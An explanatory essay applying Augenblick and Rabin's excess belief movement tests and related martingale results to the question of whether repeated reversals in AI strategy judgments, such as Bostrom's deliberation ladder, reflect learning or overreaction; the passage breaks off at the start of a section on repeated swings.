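# Excess belief movement: testing whether repeated reversals in AI strategy judgments reflect learning

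## Why strategic judgments reverse, and why the reversals can be tested

Excess belief movement is a measure from behavioural economics of how much more a person's probability estimates move than what she learns can justify. A careful reasoner may change her mind many times, but on average her beliefs move only as much as her uncertainty falls. Someone who keeps making large revisions and stays as unsure as before is therefore probably mishandling her evidence. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this idea into statistical tests in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* and applied them to geopolitical forecasters, an algorithm that predicts baseball games and a sports betting market.

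The same idea applies to planning for advanced AI, where judgments often reverse. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a pause in AI development. She first concludes that a pause would help, because safety researchers would gain time, and then that it would do harm, because the work would move to less careful developers. A further argument brings her back to her original view. Each reversal between "this does more good than harm" and the opposite is a sign flip. She may be learning, with each argument correcting a real mistake in the one before, or she may be giving too much weight to whatever she heard last, and the two can feel much the same to her.

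### The deliberation ladder

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this pattern a name in a talk at an Oxford conference on effective altruism. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, begins with the "crucial consideration", an argument or fact that would overturn one's conclusions about where to direct effort, where an ordinary consideration would only adjust them. A deliberation ladder is a sequence of crucial considerations about the same goal that point in opposing directions. His main technological example, which draws in part on Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, asks whether to favour more funding for nanotechnology:

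1. Fund it. Nanotechnology could bring advances in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Do not fund it. Armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it. Somebody will develop it sooner or later, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it instead.
4. Do not add funding. The responsible developers are already ahead, so more money only shortens the time left to prepare for the dangers.
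5. Push as hard as possible. Hardly anyone will prepare seriously until a very large project is under way. The sooner that project starts, the less knowledge it has to build on and the longer it takes, which leaves more years for preparation.
6. Oppose extra funding. Superintelligent machines or ubiquitous surveillance might arrive first and remove the danger from nanotechnology. Humanity will have to face the risks of those technologies anyway, and nanotechnology would do nothing to reduce them, so it should come last.
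7. Do not oppose it. Opponents of funding would make enemies among the scientists whose cooperation they need, and a small group has little influence on national budgets. It does better to befriend the researchers and press for safeguards.

The fourth rung keeps the reasoning of the third but adds that the existing lead makes the extra money unnecessary. The fifth depends on an empirical claim about when people begin to prepare, and anyone who doubts that claim can stop at the fourth. By the seventh, the question has become whether a small group should campaign against the funding, and a person can accept Bostrom's answer while still believing that the funding does harm. These differences matter for counting reversals because a reversal is a change of view about one fixed statement.

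Bostrom said there was no clear reason to think the ladder had reached its limit, and he found it disconcerting that the practical conclusion kept switching as the analysis went deeper. He thought such ladders were especially likely for a thoroughgoing utilitarian, who tries to maximise total welfare across the whole future, and he suggested four possible causes. First, billions of people have tried to live an ordinary good life and seen the results, but nobody has comparable experience of steering the far future. Second, the goal is hard to understand, for instance because the universe might be infinite. Third, humanity may be close enough to a pivotal point in history to make out some of what will shape the future, but too far away to see what to do about it. Fourth, thinkers may have only recently found the conceptual tools for this kind of inquiry, so that important discoveries are still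 coming quickly.

Current debates about AI supply plenty of material for new ladders. *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on how AI safety work could backfire, includes an October 2025 interview with Holden Karnofsky, a veteran of the field. Karnofsky says that alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, "seems really nice" but could do harm. A technique that fails might draw people away from one that would have worked, and one that succeeds might leave them with a false sense of security. In the same collection, the policy researcher Helen Toner grants that a small number of leading AI companies would be easier to coordinate and regulate, but worries about the consequences of so few people holding such a powerful technology. Wei Dai, also quoted there, argues that solving the safety problems company leaders already understand may be useless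 or even harmful, because it brings deployment forward while obscure problems remain unsolved.

In a 2014 talk, Bostrom's best guess was that AI should arrive a little more slowly than it otherwise would. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause briefly before full deployment, because safety research should progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system. The paper also lists over a dozen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could do damage. Work might go underground or into the military, and a pause that comes too early could leave people unwilling to pause later. The two conclusions answer different questions, so it would be a mistake to score the change as a sign flip. The 2014 talk was about the whole long-term future, while the 2026 paper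 considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

### Credence and evidence

Testing whether reversals reflect learning requires expressing beliefs as numbers. A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident that some possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it. For strategic questions, the important number is the sign credence, which is the credence that an intervention does more good than harm.

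A Bayesian is a reasoner whose credences obey the laws of probability and who revises them by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the credence and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

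Suppose an analyst has a sign credence of 0.6 for a law that would make AI companies report safety incidents. A pilot scheme will show whether companies disclose more incidents. She thinks disclosure will rise with probability 0.8 if the law does more good than harm, and 0.3 if it does not. Her odds before the pilot are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If disclosure rises, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, about 2.7, and her odds become 4, which is a credence of 0.8. If disclosure does not rise, the ratio is 0.2/0.7, about 0.29, and her odds fall to 3/7, which is a credence of 0.3. In that case she would go from thinking the law is probably good to thinking it is probably harmful without having made an error.

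### Why today's credence must already contain tomorrow's expected change

Before the pilot's results are in, the analyst can work out how likely each result is. More disclosure has probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so no increase has probability 0.4. The average of her two possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as her starting credence.

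The match holds for every Bayesian and every experiment. It is the martingale property: a Bayesian's present credence equals the average of the credences she expects to hold later. If p₁, p₂ and so on are her successive credences in one statement, then at any time t

$$E[p_{t+1} \mid p_1, \dots, p_t] = p_t$$

where E stands for the average over everything she might learn next, given her credences so far. The proof is short. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, obtains it by splitting the probability of a hypothesis H according to whether some evidence E turns up:

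$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

The left side is the credence now, and the right side is the average of the two credences she might hold afterwards. So if one result would raise a credence, the opposite result must lower it. Yudkowsky takes an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that their accusers took an evil life as proof of guilt and also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good.

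A martingale is a process like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, where no round favours either side on average. Denain and Steinhardt explain in *Beliefs Across Time* why beliefs should behave like this. If a forecaster expects new information to raise her probability on average, she should already have raised it. Their example is a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on Friday every Monday and a 20% chance every Tuesday. However often it rains, the Monday and Tuesday figures cannot both be right. If her Tuesday figures are instead 60% and 40% equally often, they average 50%, so both sets can be accurate if she says 50% every Monday but not if she says 55%.

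A Bayesian can still predict the likely direction of her next change in credence. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an analyst compares two hypotheses about a process that ends in either success or failure. Under the first, the chance of success is exactly one half. Under the second, the chance is unknown and could be anything. After five successes in a row, her credence in the second hypothesis has risen from 0.5 to about 0.84. A sixth success, with a probability of about 0.80, would raise it only to 0.90, while a failure, with a probability of about 0.20, would cut it to 0.60. She can confidently expect a small rise, and the smaller chance of a large fall offsets it exactly.

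People do not always manage this with AI. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) recalls publishing a report that gave a 5% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that the relevant advanced systems would exist by then. Together, these figures implied that if the systems did arrive, he would on average be about 92% confident of survival. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that, so the 5% was already too low when he published it.

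The same reasoning applies to someone partway up a deliberation ladder. Suppose her sign credence is 0.8, but she has learned from experience that the next argument has a 70% chance of lowering it to 0.2 and a 30% chance of leaving it unchanged. Her expected future credence is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, so either 0.8 is too high or she expects to overreact to the argument. Bostrom gave similar advice in 2014, when he suggested that people who keep meeting new crucial considerations should assume that changes in expected value are probably smaller than they appear.

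The martingale property also makes it possible to test changes in belief without knowing the right answer. Augenblick and Rabin imagine Abigail, whose credence that the Republicans will win the next presidential election starts at 35%, rises to 54% and then 78%, and falls to 44%. An observer who knows little about elections cannot tell whether she interpreted each piece of news correctly, but can still ask whether her changes, taken together, are the sort a Bayesian would often make.

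### Six explanations of frequent flips

A person who flips often may have met strong conflicting evidence, but large swings require very strong evidence. To move from 0.8 to 0.2, a Bayesian needs evidence sixteen times more probable if the intervention is harmful than if it is beneficial, and to return to 0.8 she needs equally strong evidence the other way. Some scientific results are that strong, but it is much less clear that new arguments about how governments might respond to a pause often are.

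Flips take far less evidence when an intervention's benefits and harms nearly cancel. Moving the probability of net benefit from 0.51 to 0.49 takes a likelihood ratio of only about 1.08 in favour of harm. Some strategists think they are in this position. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a 2026 essay, quotes Karnofsky's view that the odds of doing good rather than harm through ambitious AI work are "worse than 51/49", although he still considers the work worth doing. Someone with his view could flip every month even if her probability changed only slightly each time.

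Another explanation is overreaction, or treating new evidence as stronger than it is. Suppose a reasoner gives a judgment a probability of 0.6, then hears an objection that should lower it to 0.5. If she treats the objection as six-to-one evidence against the judgment, she drops to 0.2, and a similar mistake about the next argument can send her back up. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Arguments about AI strategy are mostly weak signals, so overreaction is a serious possibility here, though the study did not look at such arguments.

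Forgetting can produce the same zigzag even in someone who judges each new argument correctly. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to the prior credence, and so to earlier evidence, when updating. After five good arguments for a policy and one equally good argument against it, a person should still favour the policy, but she may not if she now gives the first five too little weight. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models a person whose beliefs come to reflect the most recent signals, which would be the latest rung on a deliberation ladder.

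Some reversals may not reflect a change of opinion. A person who writes 0.55 in spring and 0.45 in autumn may have had the same vague opinion both times and picked a different number for it. Augenblick and Rabin report that modest noise and rounding have little effect on their test, but very large errors can greatly increase the measured movement. They suggest that errors that large may be better treated as a fault to detect than as noise to correct for.

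The remaining explanation is awareness growth, which means coming to consider a possibility one had not previously conceived of. Someone who had never imagined superintelligence arriving before nanotechnology had no credence in that sequence to include in her average, and the standard martingale property does not determine how far she should move when she reaches the sixth rung.

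## The movement test: beliefs should move only as much as uncertainty falls

The test that Augenblick and Rabin devised compares two quantities, both of which anyone can compute from a list of credences.

A belief stream is the sequence of credences one reasoner gives to the same statement over time. Its movement is the sum of the squared changes:

$$\text{movement} = (p_1-p_0)^2 + (p_2-p_1)^2 + \dots + (p_T-p_{T-1})^2$$

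The uncertainty of a credence p is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, 0.16 at 0.8 or 0.2, and zero at 0 or 1. Uncertainty reduction is uncertainty at the start of a period minus uncertainty at its end, so it is negative for someone who ends it less sure than she began. Excess movement is movement minus uncertainty reduction.

Abigail's credences of 35%, 54%, 78% and 44% give a movement of 0.19² + 0.24² + 0.34², or about 0.21. Her uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.228 to 0.246, so her uncertainty reduction is about −0.02 and her excess movement is about 0.23.

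### Why excess movement averages zero

For a Bayesian, excess movement averages zero over any period and for any kind of evidence. The proof needs only the martingale property and some school algebra. Let p be the credence now and p′ the next one. The excess movement of this single step is

$$(p'-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\big]$$

When multiplied out, the two p′² terms cancel and leave 2p² − 2pp′ − p + p′, which factorises:

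$$\text{excess movement of one step} = (2p-1)(p-p')$$

The reasoner already knows p, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number. p′ equals p on average by the martingale property, so p − p′ averages zero, and so does the product (2p − 1)(p − p′). The excess movement of a longer stream is the sum of the excess movement at each step, so it averages zero too.

The analyst's pilot scheme would move her belief from 0.6 to 0.8 with probability 0.6, or to 0.3 with probability 0.4. Her expected movement is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.06. Her uncertainty starts at 0.24 and ends at 0.16 or 0.21, which is 0.18 on average, so the expected reduction is also 0.06.

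A resolving stream ends at 0 or 1, when the truth becomes known. Its final uncertainty is zero, so its expected movement equals its starting uncertainty, p₀(1 − p₀). Someone who begins at 0.5 should expect a total movement of 0.25, whether the answer comes in one announcement or in small hints over ten years. Many strategic questions never resolve. For those, the starting uncertainty is an upper limit on expected movement, because final uncertainty cannot be negative. Denain and Steinhardt state the result in this more general form.

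The test would not work if it used absolute changes instead of squared ones. Suppose a Bayesian's credence starts at 0.5 and goes up or down by 0.01 with equal probability until it reaches 0 or 1. This takes 2,500 steps on average. The squared changes then add up to 2,500 × 0.0001 = 0.25, as the theorem requires, but the absolute changes add up to 25. Smaller steps would make the absolute total even larger, so no fixed total would be suspicious. Other measures also work, including one that pairs Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, with a matching measure of movement. Augenblick and Rabin chose squares mainly because the formulas are simple and familiar to economists. The theorem also covers questions with more than two answers, such as whether a policy will help, harm or make no difference. In that case, the observer adds up the movement across all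 the answers and does the same for the uncertainty.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, keeps the central result of the 2019 draft. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025), a study of wage expectations that builds on the published version, gives the same one-step formula. The test's cutoffs and simulation results come from the draft.

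### Two coins

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the theorem with someone who watches two successive tosses of a fair coin and reports her credence that both will be heads. She starts at 1/4, so her initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, her credence rises to 1/2, and the second toss takes it to 1 or 0. If the first toss is tails, her credence falls to 0 and stays there.

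| Tosses | Belief stream | Movement | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 | +2/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 | +2/16 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 | −2/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 | −2/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so the expected movement is (5 + 5 + 1 + 1)/64 = 12/64, or 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty. If she saw both coins at once, her credence would rise to 1 a quarter of the time, a movement of 9/16, and fall to 0 otherwise, a movement of 1/16. The expected movement is again 3/16.

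None of these streams involves a mistake, yet every one has excess movement above or below zero. A positive figure for one person on one question is therefore weak evidence of a mistake unless it is very large. Abigail's 0.23 is not large enough to show that she reasoned badly.

### What the statistic detects and what it misses

In the one-step formula, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.6 at a credence of 0.8, so a fall to 0.7 contributes +0.06 and a rise to 0.9 contributes −0.06. Below one half the factor is negative, and rises contribute positively. Average excess movement is therefore positive when high credences tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, back toward one half, where uncertainty is greatest. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 adds 0.36, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 adds only 0.0004, although both are sign flips.

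A step that begins at exactly 0.5 adds nothing to excess movement, because 2p − 1 is zero there. Someone who always moved from 0.5 to 0.75 would violate the martingale property, yet her excess movement would be zero at every step. This is awkward for strategic questions, where 0.5 is a natural starting point. If a person hears her first argument and jumps to 0.8 when 0.6 was justified, the test will not detect the error until later evidence brings her back down.

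People who ignore evidence also pass the test. If the analyst never looks at the pilot results, she stays at 0.6, so her movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero. A Bayesian would hold the same beliefs if the pilot had never taken place. Augenblick and Rabin regard this as partly an advantage, since a reasonable person can miss news. Someone who reads every report and discards only the unwelcome ones can still fail, because her credence will drift in a predictable direction.

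An observer does not need to see every credence to apply the test. If someone publishes her credences once a year, each change combines a year's evidence, and expected movement still equals expected uncertainty reduction. If she chooses when to publish based on what she has just learned, the equality holds only for the whole series of published credences, and only if the observer adds the eventual truth at the end.

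Adding the true answer as a final credence of 0 or 1 also exposes many cases in which a person reasons correctly from a false picture of how the evidence arises. Without that entry, the test measures only whether her changes of mind are consistent with each other, and her stream would look like that of a Bayesian in a world where her picture was true.

Positive excess movement can come from a wrong starting credence as well as from bad updating. Brown and Chan imagine a Bayesian who gives a statement a credence of 0.7 and then learns whether it is true. If statements of that kind are true half the time, her average movement over many such cases is ½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.49 = 0.29, while her uncertainty falls by 0.21. Her average excess movement is therefore 0.08, even though she updates perfectly. With a starting credence of 0.6 the excess would be only 0.02, so the problem is serious mainly for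 people who start out confident and wrong.

Errors can also cancel out. If a group overreacts early in a debate and underreacts later, its average excess movement may be close to zero, so that result does not show that its members reasoned well throughout.

### Judging a single belief stream

Movement is never negative and has a known average, which limits how often it can be large. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has an expected movement of at most 0.25. If her movement exceeded 5 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. This argument, known as Markov's inequality, gives a first cutoff. An observer who sees one stream with movement above 5 can reject the hypothesis that it came from a Bayesian at the 5% level, meaning that the rule would wrongly reject a Bayesian at most one time in twenty.

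A cutoff of 5 is far too high, and Augenblick and Rabin lower it in stages. They first prove that the variance of movement is less than u(3/2 − u), where u is the initial uncertainty. For a belief that starts at 0.5, this bound is 0.3125. They then apply the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which uses both the average and the variance, to lower the cutoff to 2.69.

A different proof lowers the cutoff to about 2.07. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simpler version with a cutoff of 4. One step adds at most 1 to movement, so any stream that ends above 4 must at some point have had a total between 2 and 3. From that point a Bayesian expects at most 0.25 of further movement, so by Markov's inequality at most a quarter of the streams that reach this range can add another 1. If 5% of all streams ended above 4, at least 20% would have to reach 2. Those streams alone would raise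 average movement to at least 0.4, more than the 0.25 the theorem allows.

Numerical searches suggest that the lowest valid cutoff is about 1.31, though Augenblick and Rabin have not proved it. Even that cutoff is conservative, because it allows for the worst possible kind of evidence. In a simulation where a Bayesian sees a long run of independent signals, each 75% accurate, the correct cutoff is about 0.65, and only 0.2% of belief streams have a movement of 1.31 or more. An observer cannot safely use 0.65 without knowing how the evidence is generated, and nobody knows that for arguments about AI strategy.

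Suppose someone starts at 0.5, moves to 0.8 and then swings between 0.8 and 0.2. She passes 1.31 on her fourth swing and 2.07 on her sixth. Swings between 0.6 and 0.4 add only 0.04 each, so she would need more than fifty to reach 2.07. The single-stream test can detect a few large reversals, but it has almost no chance of detecting someone who wavers around 0.5.

No comparable test exists for too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, with the same small chance of one each day and a 50% chance of avoiding one altogether. With 100 days to go, an observer gives him a credence of 0.5. Each day without a gaffe raises it by less than 0.01, and if he wins, her total movement is only about 0.003. If he makes a gaffe, her credence falls to zero at once and her movement is large. A perfect Bayesian therefore shows almost no movement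 half the time. With more days, her movement when he wins would be even smaller, so low movement in a single stream can never rule out a Bayesian.

### Judging many streams together

Across many streams, large and small movements should balance out, and an observer can test whether they do. For 200 independent resolving streams that each start at 0.5, the expected total movement is 50. Augenblick and Rabin's worst-case bounds put the total between 14.6 and 85.4 with 95% probability. Those bounds are too wide to be very useful, so the two researchers base their main test on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many observations approximately follows a bell curve.

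The observer takes n one-step changes, which may come from different people and different questions, and computes the excess movement of each. If X is the average and s the standard deviation, the test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;X}{s}$$

For Bayesians, Z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. Suppose 100 changes have an average movement of 0.07 and an average uncertainty reduction of 0.05, so X is 0.02, with a standard deviation s of 0.08. Then Z is 10 × 0.02/0.08 = 2.5, which is good evidence that something is wrong. Ten strategists who all change their minds after the same event do not provide ten separate observations, so the streams should be independent, or s should be calculated to account for their correlation.

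Z measures how strong the evidence of a problem is, and a different figure is needed for its size. Normalised excess movement is average movement divided by average uncertainty reduction:

$$\text{normalised excess movement} = \frac{\text{average movement}}{\text{average uncertainty reduction}}$$

In the example, the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction is 0.07/0.05 = 1.4, or 40% more movement than expected. The ratio means the same for daily weather forecasts as for yearly policy opinions, so it is easy to compare across studies. It is less useful for people who learn very little, because their uncertainty hardly falls. The denominator is then close to zero and the ratio can be enormous or even negative, so the unnormalised average is a better guide.

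The bell-curve approximation can fail badly when belief changes are small. If the politician avoids a gaffe for thousands of days, the observer collects thousands of tiny excess movements, almost all of them negative, and Z will seem to prove that the observer's beliefs move too little. Augenblick and Rabin therefore advise using the test only when total movement across all streams is at least 3. They chose this figure after simulating more than 300,000 mixtures of belief changes that Bayesians could have produced. The test kept false alarms below 10% in 73% of the mixtures when the minimum total was 0.5 and in 97% when it was 3, by which point the improvement had levelled off.

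Meeting this requirement takes a lot of data. Each change of 0.1 adds 0.01 to movement, so it takes 300 of them to reach 3. A single stream that starts at 0.5 and has a movement of 3 has already exceeded the cutoff of 2.69, so in practice the Z test is for collections of streams.

The rule also doesn't guarantee a reliable result. With signals that are 95% accurate, the test wrongly rejected Bayesians 35% of the time with 10 streams and 15% of the time with 30, even though 30 streams starting at 0.5 have an expected total movement of 7.5. When evidence is this strong, most Bayesians quickly become nearly certain and a few reverse sharply. A small sample may contain none of these reversals, and the remaining streams then show too little movement for the fall in uncertainty. With 100 streams, the false-alarm rate fell to 5%.

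### Noise and rounding

People cannot report their credences exactly, and random errors push the statistic upward. Suppose someone's true credence is p but she reports p + e, where the error e averages zero and has variance σ². Her next report is p′ + e′. Substituting the reports into the one-step formula gives

$$(2p + 2e - 1)(p - p' + e - e') = (2p-1)(p-p') + 2e^2 + \text{terms that average zero}$$

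The remaining terms average zero if the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true credences. Since e² averages σ², the reported excess movement is too high by an average of 2σ² at every step.

The error in a step's later credence doesn't affect this bias, because it adds to measured movement but also lowers measured uncertainty at the end of the step, which raises the measured uncertainty reduction by the same amount. The error in the earlier credence counts twice, because it adds to measured movement and also lowers measured uncertainty at the start, which shrinks the measured reduction. In a long stream, every credence except the last is the earlier one in some step, so nearly all the errors contribute to the bias.

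Brown and Chan used this asymmetry. They analysed a survey that asked workers to spread probability over six wage ranges, but the ranges changed between interviews. To compare the answers, they had to estimate one set of probabilities by fitting a curve, and they fitted it to the later interview, where the error would do no harm. They found movement more than five times as large as uncertainty reduction. In their simulations, noise alone could produce a result that large only if respondents misreported their initial probabilities by a total of 116 percentage points across the six ranges, for instance by giving 12% to a range they thought 70% likely.

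Augenblick and Rabin also simulated the effect of noise. Their reasoner starts with a credence of 0.5 and sees 20 signals, each 75% accurate, before the answer is revealed. They describe the noise by the width of the interval that contains 95% of her reports when her true credence is 0.5.

| Width of the interval | Normalised excess movement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 1.001 |
| 0.05 | 1.006 |
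| 0.10 | 1.022 |
| 0.20 | 1.084 |

The effect is small partly because this reasoner soon becomes nearly certain, and the simulated noise shrinks as credences approach 0 or 1. If someone stays near 0.5 with an interval of 0.20, her errors keep a standard deviation of about 0.05, so noise adds about 0.005 to movement per step, or 0.10 over 20 steps. That is two fifths of the total movement a Bayesian starting at 0.5 should expect, so noise alone could give a permanently unsure strategist substantial excess movement.

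Rounding is a smaller problem. In the same simulation, rounding to the nearest 1%, 2% or 5% changed the normalised figure by no more than 0.002, while rounding to the nearest 10% raised it to 1.094. The effect is erratic, however, and when Augenblick and Rabin varied the accuracy of the signals, rounding to the nearest 5% gave results from 0.986 to 1.050.

An observer can subtract the noise after estimating it, for example by asking for the same credence twice when the person has learned nothing in between. If the two errors are independent and have the same variance σ², the average squared difference between the answers is 2σ², which is the amount to subtract from the movement measured at each step. People who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, so this method may underestimate the noise.

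Noise is a particular problem when the observer has to infer credences from text. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one language model to estimate what other models believed at each stage of choosing laboratory experiments, based on their written reasoning. They point out that the uncorrected statistic would make even a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact, so they corrected for this bias before testing the models.

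### How the test compares with others

The proof that excess movement averages zero uses the factor 2p − 1, but any quantity the reasoner already knows would work in its place. The product of that quantity and her next change in credence must also average zero. Statisticians can therefore build many tests of the martingale property, each sensitive to a different kind of error.

Calibration, the most familiar check on probability forecasts, tests whether events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. It requires known outcomes and many forecasts, and it can overlook severe forgetting. For example, someone might receive a series of signals about whether a statement is true, each 75% accurate, and base her credence only on the latest one. She says 75% after a favourable signal and 25% after an unfavourable one. If half of such statements are true, she is perfectly calibrated, because those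 she rates at 75% are true three quarters of the time. But her credence keeps swinging between 25% and 75% and she never becomes more certain, so her excess movement grows without limit.

The usual calibration test compares one forecast at a time with the outcome. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) develops a test for whole sequences of forecasts about the same event. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) covers forecasts of a quantity, such as a future price. If those forecasts form a martingale, the implied probabilities that the quantity will pass some threshold also form one, and they should be calibrated and have a known level of volatility.

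Autocorrelation tests check whether one change predicts the next. The economist William Nordhaus used a condition of this kind, called weak efficiency, which requires that revisions to single-value forecasts average zero and be uncorrelated with each other. The standard tests are unreliable for credences. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of 100 Bayesian streams, a simple correlation test wrongly rejected 67% of the time, and two common multi-period tests rejected every time. These tests assume that all changes are about equally variable, but credences change much less near 0 and 1. Versions that allow for this work better, but their results still depend on how often the observer records a credence. For example, a person who overreacts and corrects herself a month later shows negative correlation in monthly data and perhaps none in weekly data.

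Augenblick and Rabin compared the power of several tests, which is the probability that a test detects a real error. Their simulated reasoners started at 0.5 and saw 100 signals, each 75% accurate. They raised each likelihood ratio to the power 1.2 to create overreaction and 0.85 to create underreaction. They raised the prior odds to the power 0.95 to create base-rate neglect and 1.2 to create entrenchment, a predictable tendency to update further toward the view already held. The table gives the detection rate with 10 streams and then with 100, where a useless test would score about 5%.

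| Error | Excess movement | Autocorrelation (one period) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreaction | 13%, 63% | 8%, 14% | 9%, 8% |
| Overreaction | 10%, 62% | 7%, 14% | 4%, 3% |
| Base-rate neglect | 9%, 70% | 7%, 24% | 3%, 3% |
| Entrenchment | 38%, 100% | 23%, 87% | 10%, 10% |
| Starting at 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 5%, 6% | 7%, 6% | 11%, 52% |

Excess movement detects all four updating errors better than the other tests do. It is almost useless for detecting a wrong starting credence, where a simple test of whether credences rise or fall on average does far better. Augenblick and Rabin chose the errors with their own test in mind, and they accept that autocorrelation may work better for overreaction that people soon correct. With only 10 streams, the excess movement test detects moderate overreaction just 10% of the time, even when each stream has a hundred signals. A record of one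 strategist's views on ten questions would therefore reveal a bias only if it were severe, and perhaps not even then.

Most of the rival tests also ignore the size of the changes, which matters a lot for credences. Augenblick and Rabin imagine two politicians who take turns speaking until one makes a gaffe and loses. If each turn carries a one in a thousand chance of a gaffe, a Bayesian's credence that a given politician will win alternates between about 0.49975 and 0.50025. More than 90% of the time, this continues for a hundred turns, with the credence reversing direction every turn even though the Bayesian makes no error. A test that ignored size would treat these reversals the same as repeated jumps between 0.01 and 0.99, which a Bayesian would almost never make.

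A classic argument for the laws of probability is that someone whose credences break them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, shows that this argument does not constrain how forecasts change over time. If the forecaster never gives a possible outcome zero probability, a Bayesian has some chance of producing any sequence of forecasts, so even a wild record can be very improbable but not strictly inconsistent.

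Vovk's remedy is a game against a bettor called Sceptic, who starts with capital of 1 and cannot go into debt. The forecaster's credences are the prices of tickets that pay 1 if a statement is true. Sceptic buys or sells tickets at today's prices and closes his position at tomorrow's prices. A large gain in his capital means the forecasts were poor.

Excess movement is the profit from one such strategy. If Sceptic sells 2p − 1 tickets at price p and buys them back at p′, he earns (2p − 1)(p − p′). He is betting that the credence will return toward one half. He can never lose more than 1/8 on a step, so he can safely multiply his stake by four times his current capital. Against someone who swings between 0.8 and 0.2, each swing multiplies his capital by 1 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.44, so a starting capital of 1 grows to about 35 after four swings. Against a Bayesian with accurate probabilities, his capital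 would stay at 1 on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 35 is at most 1 in 35.

This limit holds however long the game lasts, so an observer can check after every new credence and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Doing the same with Z, by recalculating it after each change and stopping at the first striking result, would raise too many false alarms. The betting test does require the bettor to choose each stake before seeing the outcome, because a bettor who chose stakes after reading the whole record could appear to win a fortune against anyone. *Logic of subjective probability* (2023) connects this requirement with Cournot's principle, which says that we should not expect an event of low probability to happen if someone has specified it in advance.

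## How many large reversals a Bayesian can expect

The movement test adds up every change in a belief stream, so a few large swings can give the same total as many small ones. Counting the large swings separately gives a much stricter limit on them. In *Bounding changes in probability over time*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013) calculated the highest possible chance that a Bayesian's credence will swing up and down by a given amount a given number of times.

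### One large move

Suppose a Bayesian has credence p in a statement, and c is the chance that her credence will ever reach some higher level q. If it does, the statement is then true with probability at least q. Those cases therefore contribute at least c × q to the overall probability that the statement is true, which is p. So c × q cannot exceed p, and c is at most p/q. The same argument applied to the statement's being false gives the limit for a fall:

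$$\text{chance of rising from } p \text{ to } q \;\le\; \frac{p}{q} \qquad\qquad \text{chance of falling from } p \text{ to } q \;\le\; \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

A credence of 0.2 has at most a 1 in 4 chance of ever reaching 0.8, however many steps it takes. The same limit applies to a fall from 0.8 to 0.2.

*Predictable updating about AI risk* applies this rule to fears of an AI catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should give herself at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should give herself at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

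### Repeated swings

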